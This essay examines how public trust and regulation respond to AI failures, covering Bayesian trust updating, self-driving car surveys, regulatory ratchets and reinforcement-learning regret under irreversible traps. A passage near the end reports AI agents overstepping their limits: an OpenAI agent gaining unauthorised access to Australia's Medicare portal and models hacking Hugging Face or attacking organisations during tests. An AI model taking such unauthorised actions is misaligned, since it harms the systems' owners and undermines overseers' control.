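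People are also reluctant to use AI for reasons other than its failures. An abstract on The Living Library lists five causes of algorithm aversion, including a wish to stay in control and a belief that human experts have unique knowledge. Only one of the five, a harsher reaction to an algorithm's errors than to a person's, requires the algorithm to have made a mistake. A developer could therefore fix every fault and still face a good deal of distrust from the other four causes.

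### Why a sharp loss of trust can be rational

People can lose trust quickly and regain it slowly without being biased. Suppose a user thinks there is a 90% chance that a system is reliable, failing once in 1,000 uses, and a 10% chance that it is unreliable, failing once in 20. The odds that it is reliable are then 9 to 1.

Now the system fails the first time the user tries it. An unreliable system is 50 times as likely to fail on any given use as a reliable one. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating beliefs on new evidence, therefore divides the odds by 50:

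9 × (0.001 / 0.05) = 0.18

Odds of 0.18 to 1 mean the user is now about 15% confident that the system is reliable. The user now puts the chance that it will fail next time at about 1 in 24, up from about 1 in 170.

Each success is much weaker evidence, because even the unreliable system works 95% of the time. A success multiplies the odds by 0.999 / 0.95, or about 1.05. To restore the original confidence, enough successes must accumulate to multiply the odds by 50:

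ln 50 / ln(0.999 / 0.95) ≈ 77.8

Failures are rare whether or not the system is reliable, so a failure is more informative than a success. As a result, the user needs to see 78 successes in a row to get back to 90%.

The size of the drop depends on what else the user thinks might be true, and a small drop can last longer than a large one. If the only alternative were a system that fails once in 500 uses, one failure would cut the user's confidence from 90% to about 82%. Restoring that confidence would then take 693 successes, because the two systems would be so hard to tell apart.

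This model does not explain all the psychological evidence. Someone who trusts an industry should find its failures more surprising and therefore more informative, but White and Eiser found that good news had more effect on trust in pharmaceuticals. Confirmation bias explains that result better. People may also have doubted that the bad news was true, a possibility the example does not account for.

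The example also assumes that the system stays the same, but developers usually try to fix it. Suppose the user thinks there is a 50% chance that a repair has made an unreliable system reliable. Their confidence then rises from 15% to about 58% before they have tried the system again. Without the repair, it would take about 40 successes to raise their confidence that much. A convincing repair is therefore very valuable, but people have less reason to believe the next one if the same fault comes back, as it did on Waymo's freeway routes.

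### The hot stove effect

The user can see 78 successes only by continuing to use the system. A user who is only 15% confident in it may well stop, and their confidence will then stay at 15% even if the system is perfectly reliable.

People who overrate a system keep using it and eventually discover their mistake, while those who underrate it avoid it and never find out. The mistakes that last are therefore mostly pessimistic, even if everyone reasons correctly from what they have seen. Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

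Russell Fazio, Richard Eiser and Natalie Shook demonstrated the effect in 2004 with a computer game about beans. Each bean either added or subtracted points, and players had to learn which from its shape and markings. They found out what a bean did only by eating it. Players learned to recognise the bad beans better than the good ones, because they avoided any good bean they mistook for a bad one. This gap largely disappeared when the game also showed the value of beans they had refused.

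Because of the hot stove effect, the timing of a failure matters. A user who sees one failure and 35 successes should end up about 51% confident in the system, whatever the order. But a user who quits whenever confidence falls below 50% will leave if the failure comes first, and never see the successes. The same user will stay if the failure comes after the 35 successes. Tay and Galactica both failed within two days of launch, before most people had any good experiences with them to weigh against the bad.

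Quitting below 50% is a fairly good rule for an individual. Under it, about 83% of the users of an unreliable system would quit within their first 35 uses, but only about 3% of the users of a reliable one would, a loss its developer could easily survive.

A failure does much more damage when it is public. If each failure is private, a reliable system loses only the few people who experience one. If everyone hears about the same failure, they may all lose confidence at once, including people who have never used the system. News reports rarely include the number of successes per failure, and many people then avoid the system, so they don't find out for themselves how reliable it is (the hot stove effect).

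Developers can make the same mistake as users, as Meta may have done after Galactica.

The bean game also suggests a remedy, letting people see good results without taking the risk themselves. They might hear about a friend's ride, read independent safety figures or watch the cars drive past every day. This works only if the system is still operating somewhere, because a complete withdrawal prevents new evidence of improvement as well as further failures.

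### Did fear of self-driving cars last?

If failures cause lasting losses of trust, surveys should show fear rising after a well-known crash and staying high. AAA, the American motoring association, has regularly asked drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car.

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride | Notable event shortly before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
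| December 2017 | 63% | |
| April 2018 | 73% | Uber's fatal crash, March 2018 |
| 2019 | More than 70% | |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| 2023 | 68% | |
| 2024 | 66% | Cruise's crash, October 2023 |
| 2025 | 61% | |

The 2018 figures seem to fit the prediction. Fortune (2018) reported that fear rose by ten points in four months. A year after Uber's crash, Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found little sign of recovery. But fear had been even higher in early 2017, before the crash. Uber's failure may have reversed a recent improvement, or the low figure in December 2017 may have been partly a fluke.

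It is hard to say how long the effect of the 2018 crash lasted. Fear was much lower by 2022, but AAA had changed its method, and its figures are comparable only from 2021 onward, according to AutoVision News' *AVs Fail To Gain Consumer Trust*. That change could explain some or all of the drop between 2019 and 2022.

The 2023 Cruise crash does not fit the prediction. The share of drivers who were afraid rose from 55% to 68% in AAA's 2023 survey, which AASHTO Journal described, but AAA carried out that survey before the crash. In the next survey, a few months after the crash, 66% were afraid and another 25% were unsure, as Carey reported for AAA. Anyone who compared only 2022 with 2024 would see an 11-point rise and might wrongly blame Cruise for it. The crash may have slowed a recovery, but the survey shows no new increase in fear.

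By January 2025, the share of drivers who feared self-driving cars had fallen to 61%, according to F&I Magazine's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). The share who would trust one fell from 14% in 2021 to 9% in 2024, then recovered to 13% in 2025. AAA's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* adds that 53% of drivers would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. Each survey covered only about 1,000 drivers, so changes of about four points could easily be chance. The safer conclusion is that trust was low throughout.

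Other surveys also show little national recovery. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) scores consumers' comfort with self-driving vehicles at 39 out of 100, the same as in 2024 and up from 37 in 2023. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of people who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58%, so understanding the technology better did not make people more comfortable with it.

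AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) covers a longer period. Trust in fully self-driving cars declined over those years, as did comfort with robotaxis. Trust rose in systems that steer and control the car's speed while a human driver stays in charge. Many newer cars have such systems, so drivers can see them work every day, whereas few Americans have ever been in a robotaxi. The hot stove effect would predict this pattern, although people may simply prefer to stay in control.

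The foundation also had answers from 316 drivers who took part both in 2019 or 2020 and in 2024 or 2025. The share preferring one of the two highest levels of automation fell from about 34% to about 25%. More than half of those who had originally preferred one of these levels later chose a lower one, but that figure alone exaggerates the overall shift, because people who start at the top of a scale have little room to move except down, and many who started at the bottom moved up. The foundation warns that these drivers may not represent the country.

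### Riding in one, or living near one

People who have ridden in driverless cars are much more positive about them. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) and found that 71% would be uncomfortable riding in one. Among the few who had done so, 40% would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else.

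This does not prove that riding in a driverless car builds trust, since people who already trusted the cars were more likely to try one. A survey by Cox Automotive, a car-industry services company, gives stronger evidence because it asked passengers whether their opinions had changed. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reported that 83% of robotaxi passengers said their opinion of self-driving cars had improved. People's memories of their earlier opinions are unreliable, but the figure is high enough to suggest that riding in one does help.

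Cox also found that more people had used robotaxis, and more were open to them, than Pew did. According to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, 18% of Americans said they had used a robotaxi and 55% were open to it. Robotaxi services grew during 2026, but probably not fast enough to explain the whole gap between Pew's 5% and Cox's 18%. The two surveys probably reached different groups, and Pew's sample is the better guide to the whole population.

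San Francisco is the best place to look for a recovery in public support, because its residents experienced both the Cruise crash and the driverless cars that came after it. In September 2023, the month before the crash, 44% of the city's voters supported driverless passenger services and 51% opposed them. By July 2025, support had risen to 67% and opposition had fallen to 29%, according to GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025). GrowSF is an advocacy group that welcomes the change, but it asked the same question both times, and the 23-point rise is too large to be chance.

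The crash in San Francisco therefore did not turn the city against robotaxis for long, if at all. Opinion improved much more there than nationally. One likely reason is that Waymo kept operating after Cruise stopped, so residents saw its cars every day even if they never rode in one. Like the players who saw the value of beans they had refused, they could learn without taking the risk. Any distrust that spread from Cruise to Waymo must also have been weak enough for good experience to reverse.

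San Francisco may be unusual, and its voters' support has limits. Hundreds of Waymo cars got stuck at junctions during power cuts in December 2025. A San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, which Mass Transit republished the following spring, still found that 42% considered self-driving cars a good thing, 39% had mixed feelings and 18% reacted negatively. The Chronicle and GrowSF asked different questions, so their results cannot show whether support fell after the power cuts.

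All of these surveys came before California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026. Most earlier tests of public trust followed a company's first serious failure, but Waymo's passengers now have to decide whether to trust a second fix for the same fault. Waymo's cars still drive on the city's surface streets, where people can watch them.

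## Do rules made after a failure ever loosen?

San Francisco's voters could warm to driverless cars without any official decision, but a rule made after a failure stays in force until a legislature or an agency changes it. The rule also applies to companies that had no part in the failure. If such rules only ever tighten, each AI failure restricts later developers slightly more, even after the public has forgotten it.

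### The regulatory ratchet

Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan compared regulation to a ratchet, which turns in only one direction, in *Going by the Book* (1982), their study of why American regulators so often enforce rules unreasonably. Accidents and scandals lead to new rules, which tend to stay after the alarm has passed.

Fear of blame is much of the reason officials are slow to loosen rules. If an official relaxes a rule and someone then dies in an accident the rule might have prevented, newspapers can name both the victim and the official. If the official keeps a useless rule, the people who lose out mostly never learn what they missed, such as a cheaper fare or a safer car two years sooner. A cautious official will therefore keep some rules that do more harm than good.

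Companies often lose interest in repealing a rule once they have paid to comply with it. A company that has already bought the equipment and hired the staff saves little from repeal, and the rule makes it harder for new companies to compete. It may also be nobody's job to ask whether the rule still makes sense, and ten years without an accident don't put the subject on the agenda the way an accident does.

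Some of the evidence for a ratchet comes from counting rules and pages. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Pitching Retrospective Review as a Cure for Regulatory Accumulation* reports that American federal agencies add thousands of rules a year, seldom remove old ones, and have filled more than 175,000 pages. The Mercatus Center, a think tank that generally favours less regulation, also describes rules accumulating after major events. But page counts are a poor measure of strictness, because rules that permit something also add pages. California's rules, for example, grew longer when the state allowed driverless trucks.

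The law professors Bagley and Revesz (2006) criticise the theory, disputing the common assumption that agencies tend to regulate too much. An industry bears the cost of a rule directly and can afford lobbyists, while the people the rule protects are usually numerous and badly organised. This reasoning suggests that rules will often be too weak and that companies will be quite good at getting them removed.

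In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs found that American government grew during each war or depression and shrank afterwards, but not all the way back. He attributed this partly to people becoming used to the new powers and no longer objecting to them. Higgs's ratchet allows for some loosening, so a few relaxed rules do not refute it, though they would refute a strict ratchet in which rules made after failures never loosen.

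A relaxed rule counts here only if it was made in response to a failure. Regulators also write precautionary rules before they have any experience of a technology, and they can drop these later without reversing a reaction to a failure.

### The 1,500-hour rule

On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air plane stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, and crashed, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. Investigators found that the captain had responded wrongly to a stall warning. In 2010 Congress required every airline pilot to hold a certificate that normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. Until the rule took effect in 2013, a co-pilot could start with about 250 hours.

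Both pilots of the Colgan plane had flown well over 1,500 hours before the crash, so the rule would not have grounded them. Repeated attempts to weaken it have still failed. In 2022 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) refused to let Republic Airways, a regional airline, hire graduates of its own academy at 750 hours. In 2023 the House of Representatives struck out a proposal to count more simulator time towards the total, and Congress left the requirement in place when it renewed the FAA's powers in 2024.

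Fear of blame seems to be a large part of the reason. Relatives of the Colgan victims have lobbied for the rule for years, and few politicians would want to explain to them why they had relaxed it, especially after another crash. Contrary to the theory, regional airlines kept asking for relief, because they need new pilots every year and the rule's costs therefore continue. The main pilots' union defends the rule on safety grounds, although limiting the supply of pilots also helps its members' wages.

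The rule may also have lasted because it works. American airlines had almost no passenger deaths between the Colgan crash and January 2025, when a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington. But airlines also introduced better stall training and stricter fatigue limits in those years, so it's hard to say how much the extra hours contributed. The FAA has also accepted fewer hours from some pilots from the start, including 750 from military pilots and 1,000 from graduates of some four-year aviation programs.

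### Three Mile Island

The planned restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, is not clear evidence that the public has forgiven the plant for its 1979 accident. The reactor that partly melted down that March never ran again. Constellation, which owns the plant's other reactor, is now preparing to restart that one and has agreed to sell the electricity to Microsoft for 20 years.

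The closure that Constellation is reversing was a commercial decision, not a result of the accident. The undamaged reactor was shut for refuelling in March 1979, and regulators kept it shut until October 1985. It then ran for 34 years, until its owner at the time, Exelon, closed it in September 2019 because it was losing money in competition with cheap natural gas. Demand for electricity has since risen, partly because of data centres, making the reactor worth running again. The restart is therefore good evidence that a company can reverse a commercial decision, but it isn't evidence about whether safety rules loosen.

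The rules that followed the Three Mile Island accident mostly stayed in place. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission required better operator training, improved control rooms and detailed emergency plans for the area within about 10 miles of a plant. The undamaged reactor restarted under these rules in 1985. A system can therefore return to service while the rules stay in place, if its owner can afford to comply.

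Regulators eventually relaxed part of the emergency planning. In 2023 the commission adopted a rule that lets small and advanced reactors plan for a smaller area if an accident would do less harm. The change took more than 40 years and helped new designs, not the existing large plants. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the commission's regulations, which suggested that much broader loosening would follow.

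### California's rules before and after Cruise

California rewrote its rules for driverless cars in April 2026, two and a half years after it suspended Cruise's permits. Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could punish a company only by suspending or revoking its permit. The DMV had used that power against just two companies, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

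One was Cruise, and the other was Pony.ai, one of whose test cars hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021. In 2022 the DMV gave Pony.ai its permit back on condition that it used a safety driver, withdrew it again because its test drivers had safety violations on their records, and restored it by the end of the year. So even under the old rules, the DMV was willing to readmit a company more than once. Pony.ai later moved its operations to China.

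The old rules also made the DMV reluctant to act. In August 2023 Cruise's cars blocked emergency vehicles, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV did not want to remove the company from the roads, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. The crash that ended the service happened less than two months later.

| Subject | 2018 rules | 2026 rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalties | Suspension or revocation | Also limits on fleet size, area, roads, weather or hours |
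| Traffic violations | No procedure for citing the company | Police can issue a notice of noncompliance |
| Testing | No set distance before the next permit | 50,000 miles at each stage, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles |
| Crash reports | Required for test vehicles | Required for all vehicles |
| Disengagement reports | Required for test vehicles | Dropped in favour of reports on system failures, stranded cars and hard braking |
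| Heavy vehicles | Prohibited | Allowed, with exceptions |

Several of the stricter rules came from California's legislature. In 2024, after complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials, it required companies to run an emergency telephone line and allowed police to issue notices to them. The state's DMV now expects a company to answer emergency workers within 30 seconds, and to direct its cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's request. The power cut of December 2025 showed why such deadlines might be useful. Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes each, and the company left one emergency dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes.

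Under the rules, the notices carry no penalty, whereas a human driver would face a fine and eventually lose their licence. Police do not have to send the DMV a copy. Instead, the company must forward each notice within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer thought the car was dangerous. The California State Assembly paper points out that it is unclear how the police could check that the company has done so.

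It is less clear whether the power to impose partial restrictions makes the rules stricter or more lenient. The DMV had formally acted against only two companies in the previous eight years, but it used the new power against Waymo less than seven months after adopting it. The DMV may intervene more often now that it has a milder option. Under the old rules, though, it would have had to either negotiate with Waymo or take all of the company's driverless cars off California's roads, including those on surface streets.

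California now allows heavy driverless trucks and lets public bodies and universities run driverless buses of up to 14,001 pounds. Driverless trucks still may not carry hazardous materials, bulk liquids, oversized loads or household belongings being moved.

However, the ban on heavy vehicles was a precaution. California included it in its 2018 rules before any driverless truck had failed there. Disengagement reports, which recorded when the software gave up control or a driver took over, were also part of the original system. The DMV therefore dropped some early precautions while adding rules based on what had since gone wrong. This is only weak evidence for the ratchet, because the new rules are a few months old and nobody has had much time to seek their repeal.

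Robotaxi companies must also meet the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, which the DMV's revision did not change, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

Federal regulators have loosened a rule that hindered driverless trucks. Drivers who stop on a highway shoulder normally have to set out warning devices on the road, which a driverless truck cannot do. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that a federal agency has allowed these trucks to use warning lights on the cab instead. The change adapts a rule written for human drivers rather than undoing a response to an AI failure, though a truckers' association called it a relaxation of safety standards.

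### How the EU banned one use of AI and postponed other rules

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the European Union's 2024 AI Act. It postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems and banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, including "nudification" apps.

The ban was mainly a response to Grok, xAI's chatbot on X. In early 2026, users used it to generate thousands of nude images of people, including minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The European Commission had already proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act. The Parliament's campaign for a ban began in mid-January, at the height of the scandal, according to Eunews.

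The Commission had also admitted to a member of the Parliament that existing law left a gap, and The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* says this gave the ban its political impetus. France and Spain pressed for the ban, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the whole law without it. The Omnibus names no company, and its preamble refers to the widespread use of such systems. Nudification apps were a known problem before Grok, which is why the EU did not write a rule about one chatbot. Grok is probably the reason it acted in 2026.

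A developer can escape the ban by improving its system. The law prohibits products intended to create the forbidden images, and products that foreseeably and repeatedly produce them because the developer has not taken reasonable precautions. A general image generator with good filters can stay on the market, but its developer must fix the filters if people find ways around them. Except for apps that have no other purpose, the ban is closer to a condition for being on the market than to a permanent exclusion.

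Few established companies have a reason to fight the EU's ban on AI nudifiers. Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, told Tech Policy Press (*EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*) that most AI providers already had safeguards and would pay very little to comply. Politicians would gain almost nothing by repealing the ban, and most people would not mind if it stayed. If any recent AI rule proves permanent, it will probably be this one.

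The EU's ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes began to apply on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), the Commission was still collecting comments on its draft guidelines, and 81 members of the Parliament had warned the previous week that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban.

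Legislators said they postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They did not argue that high-risk AI had turned out to be safer than expected. The duties for stand-alone systems will now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products will start in August 2028.

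Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the law through the European Parliament, described it as "pressing the pause button on the AI Act", according to the Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act*. The pause will end without another vote. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Commission wanted the start date to depend on whether the standards were ready, but the Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates.

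The EU also weakened a duty that already applied. Companies had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. But this duty, again, was a precaution rather than a response to a failure. The one part of the Omnibus that clearly followed a public failure made the law stricter.

The AI Act requires the Commission to review the list of prohibited practices, whereas the ratchet theory assumes that usually no one is assigned to review such rules. The Commission missed the August 2025 deadline for its review.

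### Police facial recognition

The clearest examples of loosening come from American restrictions on police use of facial recognition. Cities and states began to ban it in 2019, as researchers reported that the software made more mistakes with darker-skinned faces. In January 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a false match. Many supporters also feared mass surveillance, even by accurate software, so the bans were only partly a reaction to failure.

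New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, shortly after its police admitted using it through other agencies. Murders then rose sharply. In July 2022, the city council voted to let the police use it again when investigating violent crimes.

Virginia loosened its rule on facial recognition after about a year. In 2021 it barred local police from using the technology without the legislature's specific approval, and in 2022 it allowed them to use software that had scored at least 98% in federal tests. Scatter Lab set a similar target before it relaunched Iruda, but Virginia relies on an outside body to do the testing. The 98% is a true-positive rate, which is how often the software finds the right person when that person's photo is in the database. It leaves out the mistake that can lead to a wrongful arrest, where the right person's photo is missing and the software picks out someone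 innocent.

Other states relaxed their restrictions in narrower ways. Vermont made an exception in 2021 for investigations of child sexual exploitation. California banned facial recognition in police body cameras for three years from 2020, and the ban lapsed at the start of 2023. An end date removes much of the problem that Bardach and Kagan described, because the rule expires unless officials who want to keep it make the case for renewing it.

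The loosening was far from universal. Boston, for example, kept its ban. It also seems to have depended on who wanted the technology back. Police departments are part of the government, and they could blame the ban when a violent crime went unsolved. Officials then risked blame for keeping the rule, rather than for loosening it as they usually would. A company whose chatbot is banned has no comparable argument.

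A rule can also loosen without a vote. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private network of facial recognition cameras for about two years, although the 2022 rules allowed only searches in specific investigations. The police chief paused the alerts while the department reviewed them.

### The responses to OpenAI's agents

Governments have not yet decided how to respond to the most serious recent failures. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Its review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

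In November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Companies would have to report incidents rapidly and allow independent tests of their models. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a government review also suggested making it a crime for companies to fail to take reasonable steps to stop their AI from causing harm. None of this is law. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 and has not said how large the penalties would be.

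IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reported in December 2025 that the Australian government had dropped its proposal for mandatory safeguards on high-risk AI and would rely on existing laws. The breach was only part of the reason it later changed its mind. By July 2026, two months before it heard about the breach, the government had already created an office to oversee national AI standards (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*, 2026). The breach seems to have made a plan that was already under way much tougher.

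OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report such breaches, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Companies that support a rule from the beginning are unlikely to lobby for its repeal, although they may view criminal penalties differently.

The EU is considering whether to enforce rules it already has. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that its models had attacked three organisations during tests. In early December, the Commission had sent only requests for information. It plans to open formal investigations of both companies in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The AI Act exempts some research, so the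 companies may argue that it does not cover the incidents in their tests.

An investigation could lead to a fine of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, but it would not in itself add a rule, as Australia's bill would. Even if Australia's parliament passes the bill quickly, it will take years to tell whether the rules loosen.

### A weak tendency

Rules made after a failure sometimes loosen. New Orleans and Virginia relaxed their restrictions on facial recognition within two years, and American regulators eventually relaxed some of the emergency planning that followed Three Mile Island. China also resumed issuing robotaxi licences within months of Baidu's outage, although a licence freeze is easier to end than a law.

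There is some ratchet effect. Rules made after a failure seem to loosen less often than precautionary ones, and usually only in part. The 1,500-hour rule has survived determined opposition for more than a decade. In California and the EU, legislators and regulators relaxed mainly the rules they had written before they had much experience with the technology. Higgs's version of the ratchet, in which government retreats part of the way, describes this better than Bardach and Kagan's.

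Even this conclusion is tentative, because nobody has tracked a representative sample of AI rules from the failures that caused them, and the cases here are well known partly because people fought over them. Most of the AI rules are also less than three years old. If California still has all its 2026 additions in 2036, despite a much better safety record, the case for a ratchet will be far stronger.

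Whether a rule loosens seems to depend more on how well each side is organised than on how shocking the failure was. Victims' families and a union defend the pilot rule, while police departments campaigned to get facial recognition back. A new AI developer that wants a rule relaxed may have no such allies, and established competitors that already comply may prefer to keep it.

A rule that never loosens is often less of an obstacle than it sounds for a developer trying to return. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between the start of 2023 and September 2025, according to the California State Assembly paper. At that average pace, its fleet would cover the 50,000 miles California now requires at each stage in less than a day. A newcomer with ten cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need 50 days. Most of the rules here make operating more expensive, and companies with money can afford that.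 The added expense matters most to a company like Cruise, whose owner was already wondering whether the business was worth the money.

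## What happens to a learning system's guarantees when a mistake can end its deployment?

A developer can keep learning from its mistakes under a rule that makes operating more expensive, but not under a ban imposed after its first serious failure. Reinforcement learning, in which AI programs learn by trial and error to earn rewards, offers a way to work out how much difference this makes. Researchers have proved that some learners eventually do almost as well as if they had known the best strategy from the start. Nearly all of these proofs assume that the learner can recover from any mistake.

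### A deployment as a Markov decision process

The standard model of such a learner's environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the chances of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on how the learner got there.

A simple MDP for a deployed AI system has three states, and each step lasts a month.

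| State | The developer's options | Next month | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running | Operate cautiously or expand quickly | Still running, or suspended or banned after a failure | 1 |
| Suspended | Repair the system or wait | Running again, or still suspended | 0 |
| Banned | None that help | Still banned | 0 |

The learner here is the developer and its system together. It starts without knowing the probabilities involved, such as how much riskier it is to expand quickly, and has to learn them by operating.

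Regret is the reward a learner loses compared with a reference policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. If the best policy would keep the system running for 110 months out of 120 and the learner manages only 95, its regret is 15 months. Some regret is unavoidable because the learner has to try things to find out what works. Researchers aim for regret that grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per month shrinks towards zero. For example, if regret grows with the square root of time, a learner that runs four times as long has twice the total regret and half the average regret per month.

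Recoverability is the assumption that a learner can make up for any mistake by acting well afterwards. A trap is a state that a learner can enter but never leave, and in which it does badly. The second condition is needed because some irreversible changes are harmless. For example, a start-up that wins its first permit may never go back to being a company without one. The banned state is a trap because the developer loses every month's reward from then on, so its regret grows linearly with time.

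### Why the usual guarantees fail

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, showed how regret depends on the difficulty of getting from one state to another. They defined the diameter of an MDP, D, as the average time the quickest policy needs to travel between two states, for whichever pair takes longest. With S states, A actions and T steps, their algorithm's regret is at most about

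D × S × √(A × T)

if one ignores constants and logarithms. They also proved that every algorithm has regret of at least about √(D × S × A × T) in some MDP, so slow recovery is costly however clever the learner is. In the earlier conference version, Auer, Jaksch and Ortner explain that a learner trying out an inferior action may land in a "bad part" of the MDP and need about D steps to get out.

The algorithm is deliberately optimistic. Among all the MDPs that fit the data so far, it picks one of the most favourable and acts as though it were real. The learner then either earns a high reward or discovers that its guess was wrong. This is a sensible way to learn when the system can recover from a mistake in nine months. But no policy can get a banned system running again, so a ban makes the diameter infinite, and the formula then puts no limit on regret.

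Other researchers instead divide the learner's time into episodes and assume that it resets to the starting state after each one, as in a series of chess games. This assumption fits training in a simulator. It also partly fits a company with many products, since Microsoft could start again with Zo after Tay. A ban is a trap for the banned product, but it is a trap for the developer only if it also covers whatever the developer would launch next.

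*Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) improves on earlier bounds for learners that never get a reset, but its results for ordinary regret still assume that the learner cannot get stuck in a worse part of the MDP.

A small simulation in *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested an ordinary learner with no safeguard against irreversible mistakes. The learner had to steer a point to a goal past an expanding region that pulled it in, and nobody reset it if it got stuck. It always succeeded when the environment was fully reversible. At an irreversibility setting of 0.25, it was trapped 63% of the time and succeeded 25% of the time. At 0.5, it was trapped 85% of the time and never succeeded. Adding a "shield" that took reversibility into account prevented trapping at the lower setting and doubled the success rate to 50%. These results come from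 only eight trials of one simple task, so their direction is more informative than the exact figures.

### Heaven or Hell

A better algorithm cannot learn to avoid traps by itself. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) shows why with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". A learner has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner has no information about which is which.

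Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0, and the learner picks the first action with probability x. If the first action leads to Heaven, the learner's expected regret over T steps is about (1 − x) × T. If it leads to Hell and the other action leads to Heaven, the expected regret is about x × T. One of these is always at least T/2, so every learner does badly in at least one of the two worlds. More computing power does not help, because the learner can only find out which action leads to Heaven by making the choice.

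Developers usually have the safer option of not launching. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a learner that can either act or abstain in each situation. Abstaining always earns zero, and the learner doesn't find out what acting would have earned. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

Liaw and Plaut prove that caution is necessary but sometimes insufficient. A learner that always acts on its first turn, however strange the situation, can have infinite expected regret. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, no learner can guarantee that its average regret will shrink, because there is nowhere safe to experiment. Their algorithm acts only in situations fairly close to ones where it is known to do well, and permanently stops acting in any region where the evidence shows that acting is harmful. Its average regret shrinks as long as the situations come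 from a fixed distribution.

Google's block on the gorilla label is a real-world example of abstention, and it prevents Google from learning through ordinary use whether its software would still make the mistake.

### How a banned learner can count as optimal

Some guarantees do hold in MDPs with traps, but only because they concern how well the learner acts from whatever state it has reached, rather than how it compares with a policy that never made its mistakes.

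One such measure is γ-regret, which Zamir and colleagues also study. At each step it compares the learner's reward with the most that any policy could expect to earn from the learner's current state, averaged over the future with more weight on the near term. Suppose a developer could earn 1 a month for 120 months by operating cautiously. Instead, it expands recklessly in the first month, earns 1 and is banned for the remaining 119. Its ordinary regret is 119, but its γ-regret is zero, because it earned as much as the benchmark in the first month and no policy could earn anything after the ban.

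A related standard is asymptotic optimality. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) calls a learner strongly asymptotically optimal if it plays optimally in the limit in every environment of a given class. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that "an agent in a trap is (finally) acting optimally".

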